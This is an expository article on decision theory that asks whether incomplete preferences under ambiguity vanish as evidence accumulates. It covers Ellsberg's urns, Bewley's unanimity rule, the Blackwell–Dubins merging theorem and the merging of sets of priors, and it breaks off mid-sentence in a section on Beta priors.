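# Whether incomplete preferences under ambiguity disappear as an agent gathers more information

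## What are incomplete preferences under ambiguity?

An agent has incomplete preferences if, for some pair of options, it neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them. One source of incompleteness is ambiguity, which is uncertainty for which the agent has no single probability distribution. Someone who can only put the chance of rain between 30 and 60 percent may be unable to rank a picnic against a lunch indoors, even if they know exactly how much they would enjoy each in any weather. More information could remove this incompleteness by narrowing the range to a single probability, but whether it does depends on what the preferences are like and how evidence changes them. A theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962 gives some reason to expect the range to narrow. Under a condition on their starting points, two agents who assign different probabilities come to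 agree as they watch the same growing stream of evidence.

### Risk and ambiguity

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where the agent knows the probabilities, from uncertainty, where it does not. For decades it was unclear whether this distinction affected behaviour, or how. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, used two urns to identify a difference. Each urn holds 100 balls, and every ball is red or black. The known urn holds exactly 50 of each colour. The player has no information about the ratio in the unknown urn, which may contain anything from 0 to 100 red balls. A bet pays $100 if the player draws the colour they called, and nothing otherwise.

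Most people whom Ellsberg asked did not care which colour they bet on, in either urn. Asked which urn they would rather draw from, most chose the known urn for a bet on red and chose it again for a bet on black. No assignment of probabilities fits this pattern. If preferring the known urn for red means thinking red more likely there, then red has a probability below one half in the unknown urn. By the same reasoning, so does black, and the two probabilities add up to less than 1, although every ball is red or black.

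Ellsberg collected these answers informally, from hypothetical questions, so the exact proportions matter little (and a small minority preferred the unknown urn both times). He was more impressed that many people stuck to such choices after he had shown them the conflict with the standard axioms of rational choice. One of them was Leonard Savage, who had formulated those axioms. Ellsberg pointed out that the choices must violate at least one of two requirements: that the agent can order all its options, and Savage's sure-thing principle, under which a payoff that two options share should not affect the choice between them. A theory of ambiguity can therefore drop the complete ordering, or keep it and drop something else.

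### The unanimity rule

An act is an option whose consequence depends on which state of the world obtains. For example, a bet on red from the unknown urn pays $100 in the states where the ball is red and nothing in the others. Preferences over acts are complete if, for any two acts f and g, the agent prefers f, prefers g, or is indifferent. Preferences are always complete in ordinary expected utility theory, where the agent has one probability distribution P and one utility function u. The agent ranks each act f by E_P[u(f)], the average utility of its consequences weighted by P, and any two numbers can be ranked.

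Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, a paper that had circulated since 1986, worked out what is left when one drops completeness and keeps the other axioms. These include transitivity, the principle that more utility is better, and independence, which requires that mixing two acts with the same third act in the same proportion leaves their ranking alone. What is left is a set C of distributions in place of a single one, together with a rule for using it:

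f is preferred to g if and only if E_P[u(f)] > E_P[u(g)] for every P in C.

This is the unanimity rule. C is the set of priors, which are all the distributions the agent treats as admissible before seeing the evidence. Every P in C assigns the same probability to any event whose probability the agent knows, such as a fair coin landing heads, so Bewley's agent ranks ordinary lotteries just as an expected utility maximiser would. The agent's preferences can be incomplete only where the distributions in C differ.

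Suppose the agent knows that a coin is slightly bent but not which way, and treats every chance of heads from 0.4 to 0.6 as admissible. Ticket H pays $100 if the coin lands heads. Ticket L pays $100 with a known chance of 0.5. Assume utility is proportional to money. Ticket L is then worth $50 under every distribution in the set, while ticket H is worth between $40 and $60, depending on the distribution. Some distributions favour H and others favour L, so the unanimity rule yields no preference either way.

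Being unable to rank two tickets is different from being indifferent between them. An indifferent agent will prefer whichever ticket comes with a small bonus. If $5 is added to ticket L, L is worth $55, but H is still worth more under some distributions and less under others. If the $5 is added to H instead, H is worth between $45 and $65, which is still more than L's $50 under some distributions and less under others. The agent prefers L with the $5 to L without it, but can't rank either against H. It can rank the two tickets only if the bonus is more than $10. In Bewley's theory, an agent is indifferent between two acts only when they have equal expected utility under every distribution in C, which is seldom true of two ambiguous acts when C contains several priors.

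According to an old objection, incomparability of this sort never shows up in behaviour. Someone offered H or L will take one of them, and if then offered a small bribe to switch, they will either accept or refuse. Bewley concedes that incomparability is an empty category for anyone who infers preferences directly from choices, but replies that preferences explain only some choices. An agent that cannot rank H and L may still pick H, and that choice need not express a ranking.

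### Staying put

That reply would leave the theory with little to predict, so Bewley adds a second assumption, called inertia, that the agent leaves the status quo only for something it prefers. If two agents have the same beliefs and tastes but one holds H and the other holds L, neither will swap for the other ticket. Adding $5 to the offer doesn't change this, but adding $11 makes both of them swap. An agent that starts with neither ticket will buy H only for less than $40, and if it already owns H it will sell only for more than $60, so it doesn't trade at prices in between. Bewley thought this reluctance to trade might explain why people so rarely bet against each other when they disagree, and why many kinds of insurance have no market.

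He claims only that inertia is consistent with rationality, not that rationality requires it. In his view, it would be just as rational to move to an option that one cannot compare with the status quo. Inertia can, however, prevent a sure loss. Suppose an agent holds L plus $5 and swaps freely between options it cannot rank. It may trade L plus $5 for H, then H for plain L, and end up $5 poorer for certain. Inertia blocks both trades, but it is only one of several policies for an agent that has to act without a ranking.

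### Ambiguity without incompleteness

Another response to Ellsberg's urns is to keep the ordering complete. The best-known rule of this kind is maxmin expected utility, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler axiomatised in 1989. Like Bewley's theory, it starts from a set of priors, but it gives each act a single number, its lowest expected utility over the set. The agent prefers the act with the higher number. Because any two numbers can be compared, the agent can rank any two acts. The table applies both rules to the bent coin.

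| Choice | Value of the H option | Value of the L option | Unanimity rule | Maxmin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H or L | $40 to $60 | $50 | no ranking | L |
| H plus $5, or L | $45 to $65 | $50 | no ranking | L |
| H, or L plus $5 | $40 to $60 | $55 | no ranking | L |
| H plus $15, or L | $55 to $75 | $50 | H plus $15 | H plus $15 |

Maxmin also accounts for the choices that Ellsberg observed. If some priors in the set give red a low chance in the unknown urn and others give black a low chance, either bet on that urn has a poor worst case, so the agent prefers the known urn for both bets. The unanimity rule permits those choices but doesn't predict them. Bewley writes that Ellsberg's findings neither confirm nor contradict his theory, and he considers it an advantage of the Gilboa–Schmeidler preferences that they fit the findings.

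Maxmin violates independence. A bet on heads and a bet on tails each have a worst case of $40, so a maxmin agent is indifferent between them. Independence then requires the agent to stay indifferent if we mix each bet equally with the heads bet. Mixing the heads bet with itself changes nothing, so it is still worth $40. But if a fair coin decides whether the agent gets the tails bet or the heads bet, the ambiguity disappears, because the chance of winning is exactly 0.5 however the first coin is bent. That mixture is worth $50, so the agent strictly prefers it to either bet alone.

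In *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010) combine both rules in one agent with two preference relations. The first contains the preferences that the agent could convince others are right, and it may be incomplete. The second contains the preferences that nobody could convince the agent are wrong, and it is complete because the agent must eventually decide. Two conditions link the relations. The complete relation must contain every preference in the incomplete one. And when the incomplete relation does not rank an ambiguous act at least as high as an unambiguous one, the complete relation favours the unambiguous one, which is why L beats H. Given these conditions and separate axioms on each relation, the same set of priors and the same utility function represent both relations, the incomplete one by unanimity and the complete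 one by maxmin.

Gilboa and colleagues regard the lean towards the unambiguous act as a demanding condition, and there are other ways to complete the preferences. *Objective and subjective rationality and decisions with the best and worst case* (2020), for instance, builds the complete relation from the most optimistic and most pessimistic expectations over the same set. Several priors therefore make preferences incomplete only when combined with a rule, such as unanimity, that leaves some acts unranked when the priors disagree. Preferences can also be incomplete without ambiguity, since an agent with conflicting values may fail to rank two outcomes that are both certain.

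### What evidence does to the set

An agent with one prior learns by Bayes' rule. On observing an event E, it replaces the probability P(A) of each event A by P(A | E) = P(A and E) / P(E). An agent with a set of priors can do the same to each of them and keep all the results:

C after E = { P( · | E) : P in C }.

This is prior-by-prior updating. The agent revises every distribution and drops none for having predicted the evidence badly. Bewley's axioms lead to this procedure. He assumes that the agent prefers f to g given E exactly when it prefers f to g in a modified problem where both acts yield nothing outside E. Any difference in expected utility in that problem comes from states inside E. Dividing the difference by P(E), which is positive for every prior in his theorem, gives the difference in expected utility conditional on E. The unanimity rule then applies to the updated distributions.

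*Learning from ambiguous and misspecified models* (Marinacci and Massari, 2019) gives an example in which an urn holds three balls, each red or white, and the agent is sure that either one or two are white. The agent draws with replacement. Its set contains two priors. One gives each composition a probability of 1/2, and the other gives 1/4 to one white ball and 3/4 to two. The probability that the next ball is white is 0.50 under the first prior and 0.58 under the second. After one white draw, these probabilities become 0.56 and 0.62. After ten draws, seven of them white, they are about 0.647 and 0.660.

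As the agent observes draws, the range of lotteries it cannot rank against a bet on white narrows but also shifts, so it can lose a ranking it had before. Before any draw, it cannot rank the bet against a lottery with a known winning chance of 0.55, and it prefers a lottery with a chance of 0.60 to the bet. After one white draw, it prefers the bet to the 0.55 lottery but can no longer rank the bet against the 0.60 lottery. Even after ten draws, a lottery with a chance of 0.65 falls between its lowest and highest probabilities for white, so some pairs of this kind remain unranked, though fewer than before.

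### Completeness and the single prior

Under the unanimity rule with a single, non-constant utility function, preferences are complete exactly when C contains a single distribution.

If C contains only P, the unanimity rule is ordinary expected utility, and any two acts are either ranked or tied. Now suppose that C contains two different distributions, P and Q. They must give different probabilities to some event A, say P(A) < Q(A). Let r be a number strictly between the two. Because utility is not constant, some consequence x is better than some consequence y. Let f be the act that yields x if A occurs and y if it does not, and let g be a lottery that yields x with known probability r and y otherwise. The expected utility of f minus that of g is (P(A) − r)(u(x) − u(y)) under P, which is negative, and (Q(A) − r)(u(x) − u(y)) under Q, which is positive. The agent therefore prefers neither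 act and is not indifferent between them. Tickets H and L are this construction with r = 0.5.

The condition on utility excludes only the case where utility is constant. In that case, all acts are equally good under any distribution, so the agent is indifferent between them however large its set of distributions is.

Bewley states the result for strict preference, so he has to allow for ties. He counts preferences as complete if the acts that the agent ranks strictly above or below a given act come arbitrarily close to every act. With one prior, the acts that tie with a given act form a thin surface, and even the smallest bonus breaks the tie. With two or more priors, the unranked acts fill a region with some thickness, which is why the $5 bonus did not produce a strict preference between H and L.

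Ellsberg remarked in 1961 that the set of distributions a person finds reasonable should shrink as observations accumulate, though with small samples the person may still be far from able to single one out. If an agent follows the unanimity rule and updates prior by prior, its preferences become complete if the evidence shrinks its set of priors to a single prior.

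## What does the Blackwell–Dubins theorem say, and when does it hold?

Evidence can shrink a set of priors to a single prior only if it makes every pair in the set converge. Blackwell and Dubins compared two probability distributions, P and Q, over infinite sequences of observations. Most of the literature assigns P and Q to two people who disagree, but the mathematics is the same if they are two priors that one undecided agent treats as admissible.

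### The framework and the theorem

Suppose a coin is tossed forever. A state of the world is then an infinite sequence of heads and tails, and an event is a set of such sequences. An event may depend on only a few tosses, such as heads on the third toss, or on the whole sequence, such as heads having a long-run frequency of exactly one half. F_n is the information in the first n tosses. It grows with n because the agent forgets nothing, and the full sequence of tosses determines whether each event to which P and Q assign a probability occurs. After n tosses, Bayes' rule updates P to P( · | F_n) and Q to Q( · | F_n).

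The total variation distance between the two updated distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one event:

d_n = sup |P(A | F_n) − Q(A | F_n)|, taken over all events A.

The distance d_n is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if some event is certain under one and has no chance under the other. Because A can lie arbitrarily far in the future, a small d_n means near agreement about everything still to come. In Marinacci and Massari's urn example, the two priors are only 0.013 apart after the ten draws on whether the next ball will be white. But they give probabilities of 0.941 and 0.980 to the urn holding two white balls, and so to two thirds of all future draws being white in the long run. No event has a larger gap, so the distance is about 0.04, three times the gap for the next draw.

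Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P if every event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q. Blackwell and Dubins proved the following:

If Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, then d_n → 0 with Q-probability 1.

The last phrase means that the sequences on which the distance fails to vanish have a combined probability of zero under Q. An agent with distribution Q is therefore certain that the two opinions will merge. An agent with distribution P need not be, unless P is also absolutely continuous with respect to Q. (What this certainty is worth if both distributions are badly wrong is a separate problem.)

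### Why the distance goes to zero

QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* proves the theorem by following the likelihood ratio of the two distributions. Because Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, it has a density φ with respect to P. This density is a function of the infinite sequence of tosses, and it satisfies Q(A) = E_P[φ · 1_A] for every event A, where 1_A is 1 for sequences in A and 0 for all others. Let φ_n = E_P[φ | F_n] be the P-expectation of φ given the first n tosses. This is the likelihood ratio after n tosses, which is the probability of those tosses under Q divided by their probability under P.

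After n tosses, the density of the updated Q with respect to the updated P is φ/φ_n. The two distributions differ most on the set of sequences where this ratio is above 1. Both add up to 1, so whatever extra probability Q gives to that set, it takes away from the rest. The largest difference is therefore half of the total absolute difference:

d_n = ½ E_P[ |φ/φ_n − 1| | F_n ] = E_P[ |φ − φ_n| | F_n ] / 2φ_n.

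The theorem follows if the numerator goes to zero while the denominator does not.

The denominator is easier to handle. The numbers φ_1, φ_2, … form a martingale under P, which means the expected next value always equals the present value. By the convergence theorems of Joseph Doob and Paul Lévy, φ_n tends to φ with P-probability 1, and hence with Q-probability 1. φ is also positive with Q-probability 1, because the Q-probability of the set where φ = 0 is the P-expectation of φ over that set, which is zero.

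The numerator needs more care because it averages over all the ways the sequence might continue, and φ could be far from φ_n on a few of them even when φ_n is close to its limit on the actual one. Suppose first that φ never exceeds some bound. Let W_m be the largest gap between φ and φ_k at any date k from m onwards. For every n after m, the numerator is at most E_P[W_m | F_n], which tends to W_m as n grows. Since φ_n converges to φ, we can make W_m as small as we like by choosing m late enough, so the numerator goes to zero.

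If φ is unbounded, we can choose a number M and split φ into U = min(φ, M) and the excess V = φ − U. The numerator is then at most E_P[ |U − U_n| | F_n ] + 2E_P[V | F_n], where U_n = E_P[U | F_n]. The first term goes to zero by the bounded argument, and the second tends to 2V. On any particular sequence φ is finite, so V is zero once M is large enough. Since the bound holds for every M, the numerator goes to zero, which completes the proof.

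φ_n rises when an observation is more probable under Q than under P, and falls when it is less probable. If φ_n converges to a positive number, later observations hardly change it, which is possible only if P and Q give those observations nearly the same probabilities.

### Two priors on one coin

Let P come from a uniform prior over the coin's chance of heads, p, and let Q come from a Beta(4,2) prior, which has density 20p³(1 − p) and puts more weight on high values of p. With a Beta(a,b) prior, the probability of heads on the next toss after k heads in n tosses is (a + k)/(a + b + n). Before any toss, the two agents assign heads probabilities of 0.500 and 0.667. After 70 heads in 100 tosses, they assign 0.696 and 0.698.

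The density φ at a sequence is 20p³(1 − p), where p is now the long-run frequency of heads. After the 100 tosses, φ_n is about 2.02. If the frequency stays at 0.7, φ_n tends to about 2.06. The proof needs no truncation here because 20p³(1 − p) is at most about 2.11. It needs truncation if the agents swap roles, because the density of the uniform agent's distribution with respect to the other's is 1/(20p³(1 − p)), which grows without limit as p approaches 0 or 1.

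QuantEcon shows that, in this kind of model, the distance between two forecasts of the entire future equals the distance between the two updated distributions over p. For these priors, this distance falls from about 0.35 before the first toss to about 0.02 after 100 tosses.

Merging can take far longer. In the lecture's example, a sceptic with a Beta(1,8) prior and an optimist with a Beta(8,1) prior first give heads probabilities of 0.11 and 0.89. After 600 tosses of a coin with a 0.65 chance of heads, their predictions for the next toss are only 0.011 apart, but the distance d_n is still 0.23. It falls roughly as 5.85/√n, so reaching 0.1 takes about 3,400 tosses. In the lecture's simulation of 80 coins with biases drawn from the sceptic's prior, the average distance was 0.49 after 500 tosses and 0.30 after 2,000. The slowest cases were coins that land heads less than 0.4 percent of the time,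 to which the optimist's prior gives almost no weight.

The theorem gives no bound on how long convergence takes, and it doesn't imply that the distance falls at each step. QuantEcon has an example with five states, where P assigns each state probability 0.2 and Q assigns them 0, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. The distance starts at 0.2. Learning that the state is one of the first two raises the distance to 0.5, and learning that the state is one of the last three lowers it to 0.17. Before observing which group the state is in, an agent with distribution Q expects the distance to rise to 0.23.

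### When absolute continuity fails

Now suppose one agent is certain that the coin is fair and another is certain that its chance of heads is 0.6. They will still predict 0.5 and 0.6 for the next toss after a million tosses, because no toss can change a probability of 1. The first is certain that the long-run frequency of heads will be exactly one half, and the second gives this probability 0, so the distance between their beliefs is 1 at every date.

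Every finite string of heads and tails has positive probability under both distributions, so neither agent ever sees anything they had ruled out. Absolute continuity fails only for events that depend on infinitely many tosses. An agent who thinks a coin's chance of heads is either 0.5 or 0.6, but refuses to put probabilities on the two possibilities, might use exactly these two distributions as their set of priors. They would then learn nothing from prior-by-prior updating. If they instead use several priors that each give some weight to both possibilities, as in Marinacci and Massari's urn, any two of those priors merge.

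The condition is also necessary, provided that every observation possible under Q is also possible under P. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved this in 1994, and Nielsen's *Essays on Learning and Induction* (2019) gives a short argument. Suppose that an event A has probability zero under P and probability ε > 0 under Q. P's probability for A stays at zero whatever the evidence. Q's probability for A changes with the evidence, but its expectation under Q remains ε. The expected distance between the two opinions is therefore at least ε at every date. If the opinions merged with Q-probability 1, that expected distance would have to go to zero.

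In a joint chapter, Nielsen and Rush Stewart consider the case where absolute continuity holds only in part. Any Q is a mixture δQ₁ + (1 − δ)Q₂, where Q₁ is absolutely continuous with respect to P, and Q₂ gives probability 1 to an event that has probability 0 under P. They prove that the distance goes to 0 with Q-probability δ and to 1 with Q-probability 1 − δ. An agent with distribution Q therefore assigns probability 0 to the distance settling at an intermediate value such as 0.6 or oscillating forever.

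For example, let P be the distribution that comes from the uniform prior, and let Q put weight 0.9 on P and weight 0.1 on the hypothesis that the coin is exactly fair. A long-run frequency of exactly one half has probability zero under P and 0.1 under Q, so δ is 0.9. An agent with distribution Q thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the coin is fair, in which case the two agents' opinions will move as far apart as possible. But an agent with distribution P is certain that their opinions will merge, since P is absolutely continuous with respect to Q.

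### How much the condition demands

With finitely many states, absolute continuity seems to require only open-mindedness, because agents can satisfy it by giving every state positive probability. They can't do this with infinite sequences of tosses. There are uncountably many sequences, and a prior can give positive probability to only countably many of them, so it must give probability zero to each of the others.

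Nielsen and Stewart conclude that rationality does not require two agents to agree on which events have probability zero. Requiring everyone's probabilities to be absolutely continuous with respect to a standard distribution would mean choosing that distribution, and in large spaces no distribution exists with respect to which all others are absolutely continuous. Absolute continuity is also a poor measure of how close two opinions are. It allows two agents to assign the same event probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, but not 0.000001 and 0.

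Nielsen and Stewart also doubt that the condition describes real disputes, since it requires a lot of agreement before any evidence arrives. The philosopher John Earman suggested that shared judgements about what has probability zero may be part of what makes a group of researchers one scientific community. Nielsen and Stewart reply that if this is true by definition, it can't help to show that actual researchers satisfy the condition.

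Their argument concerns different people, and it has less force against one agent who chooses all the priors. Such an agent could choose priors that agree on which events have zero probability, but the unanimity rule doesn't require this. In Bewley's theorem, every prior gives positive probability to any event the agent conditions on. The prior that is certain of a fair coin and the prior that is certain of a 0.6 coin both meet that requirement after any finite number of tosses, yet they never merge.

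### Agreement about the near future

Weak merging requires the distance between two agents' probabilities to vanish only for events in the near future, such as the next toss, rather than for the entire future. The agent who gives 0.1 to an exactly fair coin and the agent with the uniform prior merge weakly even if the coin is fair. One becomes convinced that the chance of heads is exactly 0.5, and the other that it is very close to 0.5, so they predict the next toss almost identically. They still disagree for ever about whether the long-run frequency will be exactly one half.

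A theorem Shizuo Kakutani published in 1948 shows how small the difference between weak and full merging can be. It covers agents who treat the observations as independent but may assign different probabilities at different dates. QuantEcon applies it to normally distributed observations, but it also applies to coin tosses. Suppose one agent is certain that the coin is always fair, and the other is certain that the chance of heads on toss m is 0.5 + 0.1/√m. Their predictions differ by 0.1 on the first toss, 0.01 on the hundredth and 0.001 on the ten-thousandth, so they merge weakly, but the total variation distance stays at 1. If the second agent's formula is 0.5 + 0.1/m instead, the distance goes to zero.

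The difference depends on the sum of the squared gaps. With gaps of 0.1/√m, the sum is infinite, and a long enough record of tosses separates the two hypotheses as sharply as we like. With gaps of 0.1/m, the sum is finite, and even an infinite record leaves some doubt about which is right. So two agents can agree more and more closely about each coming toss and still disagree completely about the sequence as a whole, because the small remaining gaps add up.

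The agent certain that the coin is fair and the agent certain that it has a 0.6 chance of heads fail even the weaker test, because their predictions for the next toss always differ by 0.1.

### The other conditions

The proof also assumes that P and Q are countably additive. This means that if at most one event in an infinite list can occur, the probability that one of them does is the sum of their separate probabilities. Savage's axioms for rational choice guarantee this only for finite lists. *Merging and Testing Opinions* (Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni, 2014) shows that without countable additivity, two agents can satisfy Savage's axioms and absolute continuity and still disagree for ever.

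Their example is easiest to follow with a fair coin. One agent is certain that the coin is fair and will stay fair. The other thinks this has probability one half, and that with probability one half somebody will at some date swap the coin for one that always lands tails. But this second agent gives each particular date probability zero. Countable additivity rules this out, because the zero probabilities of the dates would have to add up to one half, but finite additivity allows it.

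The probability that the swap has happened by any given date is zero. The two agents therefore give the same probability to every finite run of tosses, so no run is evidence for one agent's view over the other's. The agent who expects no swap is certain that heads will come up infinitely often. The other agent gives this a probability of one half, now and after any number of tosses, so the distance never falls below one half. If the probabilities were countably additive, the possible swap dates would have positive probabilities, and each new head would rule out some of them.

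Pomatto and colleagues also identify which finitely additive opinions avoid this problem. An opinion merges with every opinion that is absolutely continuous with respect to it exactly when it is not a mixture of two different distributions that agree about all finite runs. This result uses a slightly weaker notion of convergence than Blackwell and Dubins's, in which the probability of a large distance goes to zero. All countably additive opinions qualify, and so do some that are only finitely additive. Without countable additivity, an agent needs some other guarantee that finite evidence can separate the hypotheses that make up their opinion.

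Blackwell and Dubins also assumed that the conditional probabilities are regular, meaning that updating always gives the agent a genuine probability distribution. This is the least important of the theorem's conditions. It holds automatically for coin tosses, because each stage has finitely many possible results and Bayes' rule applies directly. It can fail, for example, when the agent observes an exact real number that had probability zero, because Bayes' formula then gives zero divided by zero. Stewart and Nielsen, in *Another Approach to Consensus and Maximally Informed Opinions with Increasing Evidence*, note that regular versions always exist when the evidence comes from finite partitions. Nielsen's short proof drops the assumption by defining the distance so that it ignores differences on sets of probability zero.

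Both distributions must be conditional on the same observations. If two people watched alternate tosses of the same coin, both might learn its bias and still disagree about whether the fifth toss landed heads, because only one of them saw it. One agent with several priors meets this condition automatically, because the agent updates every prior on the same observations. But each prior must give those observations a positive probability, or Bayes' rule doesn't define an update for that prior.

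Finally, the agents must learn by conditioning, which makes them certain of what they observe. Evidence is often less clear, as when someone glimpses a coin in poor light and becomes 90 percent confident that it landed heads. Under Jeffrey conditioning, a generalisation of Bayes' rule, they move the probability of heads to 0.9 and leave all probabilities conditional on heads or on tails unchanged. For this kind of learning, Simon Huttegger proved a merging theorem, which Stewart and Nielsen restate. Besides absolute continuity between the priors, it requires that the agents come to the same probabilities for the uncertain evidence and that those probabilities form a martingale. There must also be a limit, the same at every stage, on how far learning can raise the probability of an event that was initially very unlikely. Huttegger also found cases of uncertain learning in which disagreement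 persists.

### Agreement and truth

Two opinions might merge without being correct, since merging concerns only the distance between them. A theorem that goes back to Lévy implies that, for each event A, P(A | F_n) tends to 1 if A occurs and to 0 if it does not, with P-probability 1. An agent whose opinion is P is therefore certain that her probability for A will converge to the truth.

Lévy's theorem doesn't guarantee merging. It holds both for the agent who is certain that the coin is fair and for the agent who is certain that it lands heads with probability 0.6. Each remains certain of being right about the long-run frequency, and at least one of them is wrong. The theorem also applies to each event separately, and convergence may take longer for some events than for others, whereas merging covers all events at once. "Heads on the next toss" refers to a new event after every toss, so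 the theorem doesn't limit how much two agents can disagree about the next toss.

Doob's consistency theorem of 1949 is about learning a parameter, such as a coin's chance of heads. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (Liang 2022) states it for independent observations whose distribution is different for each value of the parameter. The updated distribution concentrates around the true value, for all true values except a set to which the prior gives probability zero. If this happens for two agents, their distributions over the parameter concentrate around the same point. This doesn't guarantee convergence in total variation, because two narrow peaks at nearly the same place can have a distance close to 1 if the gap between them is large compared with their width.

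The exception for sets of prior probability zero can be large. Liang gives the example of an agent who is certain that a parameter equals 0 and will never learn any other value. Doob's theorem holds trivially in this case because the prior gives all other values together a probability of zero. Less dogmatic priors can also fail when the unknown quantity is an entire distribution rather than a single number. David Freedman proved in 1965 that, with infinitely many possible outcomes, the combinations of prior and true distribution for which learning succeeds are rare in a topological sense. QuantEcon reports that he and Persi Diaconis showed in 1986 that an agent estimating the location of a distribution of unknown shape can fail to find the true value even if the prior gives weight to every neighbourhood of it.

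If Q is the process that actually generates the data, and Q is absolutely continuous with respect to the agent's P, the Blackwell–Dubins theorem implies that the agent's forecasts of the whole future merge with the true probabilities. Marinacci and Massari's urn satisfies this condition because each prior gives positive probability to both possible compositions, including the true one.

An agent with a smooth prior over a coin's bias does not satisfy the theorem's absolute continuity condition. Suppose the true chance of heads is exactly 0.7. The long-run frequency of heads is then 0.7 with probability 1, but an agent with a uniform prior gives that exact frequency probability zero, however many tosses it has seen. The distance between the agent's forecast of the whole future sequence and the true process is therefore always 1, even though its prediction for the next toss converges to 0.7.

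For the same reason, the theorem doesn't settle whether the uniform and Beta(4,2) agents merge with each other on a 0.7 coin. It guarantees merging only with probability 1, and both agents give probability zero to the set of sequences whose long-run frequency of heads is exactly 0.7. QuantEcon explains that they do merge, using the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, under which both updated distributions over the bias approach the same normal distribution, centred at the observed frequency of heads. Each agent merges with the coin's true process only in predictions about the near future.

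## Does a whole set of priors merge, or only pairs of them?

The Blackwell–Dubins theorem compares two distributions, but a set of priors may have infinitely many members. Even if every pair merges, the set as a whole need not shrink, because there may be no single date after which all pairs nearly agree.

Suppose an agent's set contains the distribution of a fair coin and one further prior for every finite string of heads and tails. Under the prior for HTH, for example, every toss is fair, except that the fourth has a 0.9 chance of heads if the first three are heads, tails, heads. Any two of these priors agree exactly about all future tosses once the record is longer than both of their strings. But whatever the agent has seen so far, the set contains the prior for that record. This prior gives the next toss a 0.9 chance of heads and the fair-coin distribution gives it 0.5, so a gap of 0.4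 remains however many tosses the agent sees.

To exclude such cases, we have to look at all pairs together. Stewart and Nielsen (2022), in *Distention for Sets of Probabilities*, measure how spread out a set is by its diameter, the supremum of the total variation distances between its members. After n observations, the diameter is

D_n = sup d(P( · | F_n), Q( · | F_n)), taken over all P and Q in C.

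The set merges uniformly if its diameter D_n goes to zero. For any tolerance, there is then a single date after which the distance between every pair stays within that tolerance. The diameter may rise for a while, but the agent's set shrinks to a single distribution, leaving risk instead of ambiguity, only if the diameter goes to zero.

### Finitely many extreme points

If every pair in a finite set of priors merges, the whole set merges uniformly, because the largest of finitely many distances goes to zero when each of them does. *An Approach to Consensus and Certainty with Increasing Evidence* (Schervish and Seidenfeld 1990, reprinted by Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld 1999) extends this result to some infinite sets.

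Their result concerns convex sets. A set is convex if it contains every mixture αP + (1 − α)Q of any two members P and Q. An extreme point is a member that is not a mixture of two other members. Three priors together with all their mixtures form a triangle, for example, whose extreme points are the corners (provided none of the three is a mixture of the others). Their Corollary 1 can be put as follows:

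If C is the convex hull of finitely many priors, and all its members are mutually absolutely continuous, then D_n → 0 with probability 1 under every prior in C.

The proof uses two facts about mixtures. Let P_1, …, P_k be the extreme points, and let R be a mixture of them with weights a_1, …, a_k. First, conditioning R on evidence E gives a mixture of the updated extreme points, with weights a_i P_i(E)/R(E). Second, if R and R′ are two mixtures, then for any event A, both R(A) and R′(A) lie between the lowest and highest of the numbers P_i(A), so they can't differ by more than two of the extreme points do. The diameter of the set is therefore the largest distance between two extreme points. There are finitely many such distances, and each goes to zero by the Blackwell–Dubins theorem.

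The earlier example can be extended to all mixtures of the uniform and Beta(4,2) priors. After 70 heads in 100 tosses, the posteriors from the two original priors are about 0.02 apart, so no two of the mixtures' posteriors are further apart than that. The tosses also change the weights within each mixture. The likelihood ratio is about 2.02 in favor of the Beta(4,2) prior, so a mixture that began with equal weights now gives that prior a weight of 0.67.

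Requiring the set to be convex doesn't change any preference under the unanimity rule, because if f has a higher expected utility than g under both P and Q, it also has a higher one under every mixture of them. The theorem also covers any set that fits inside a convex set of the right kind. Stewart and Nielsen point out that such sets arise naturally when people pool opinions. The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed that a group whose members disagree should start from all the weighted averages of their opinions. If the group is finite and its members' opinions are mutually absolutely continuous, Corollary 1 guarantees that shared evidence will narrow this set to a single distribution.

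Schervish and Seidenfeld also concluded that an agent could pick a different prior from the set at each date, condition it on all the evidence so far, and act on the result, and its probabilities would still converge. Such an agent wouldn't be following Bayes' rule from one date to the next. Stewart and Nielsen doubt that this result has much to do with sets in particular, because an agent that strays from one fixed prior's updates by less than 1/n at date n also converges and also breaks Bayes' rule.

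### What compactness gives

The assumption that there are finitely many extreme points is hard to drop. *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, by Cisewski, Kadane, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, summarises what happens when there are infinitely many extreme points but they form a compact set. A set is compact in total variation if it is closed and, for any tolerance, it has finitely many members such that every other member is within that tolerance of at least one of them.

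The set with one prior for each string meets this condition. A prior for a string of n tosses differs from the fair-coin distribution by 0.4/2^n, because the string has a 1/2^n chance of coming up. All but finitely many of the priors are therefore as close to the fair-coin distribution as we like. The priors are also mutually absolutely continuous, but the diameter never falls below 0.4.

A weaker kind of merging still holds. If we choose a pair of priors for each date in advance, and the extreme points are compact in total variation, the distance between the pair chosen for date n goes to zero in probability as n grows. In the example, whichever string of n tosses we choose, the record will probably not match it, and the prior for that string will then agree with the fair-coin distribution. This is little help to the undecided agent, because the diameter depends on the pair that is furthest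 apart given the actual record. Even this weaker merging may fail if the extreme points are compact only in the weak-star topology, which has a looser standard of closeness.

Cisewski and colleagues also suggest a repair for communities whose members' opinions are not mutually absolutely continuous. Each member adopts a mixture that gives some weight to everyone's opinion, though almost all of it can stay on their own. An agent could treat its priors in the same way. For example, a prior that is certain a coin is fair never merges with one that is certain the chance of heads is 0.6. The agent could replace them with two mixtures of the pair, one weighted 99 to 1 in favour of the fair coin and the other 99 to 1 against it. If the coin is fair, then after about 450 tosses even the second mixture will typically give the fair coin a probability of around 0.99. The repair works because each mixture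 gives some probability to both hypotheses, whereas each original prior ruled one of them out.

### Two sets of coin priors

Many natural sets of priors have infinitely many extreme points, so Corollary 1 doesn't apply to them. Some merge uniformly all the same.

Write a Beta prior over a coin's chance of heads as Beta(st, s(1 − t)). The number t, between 0 and 1, is the probability it gives to heads on the first toss. The number s measures how firmly it holds to t. After k heads in N tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is

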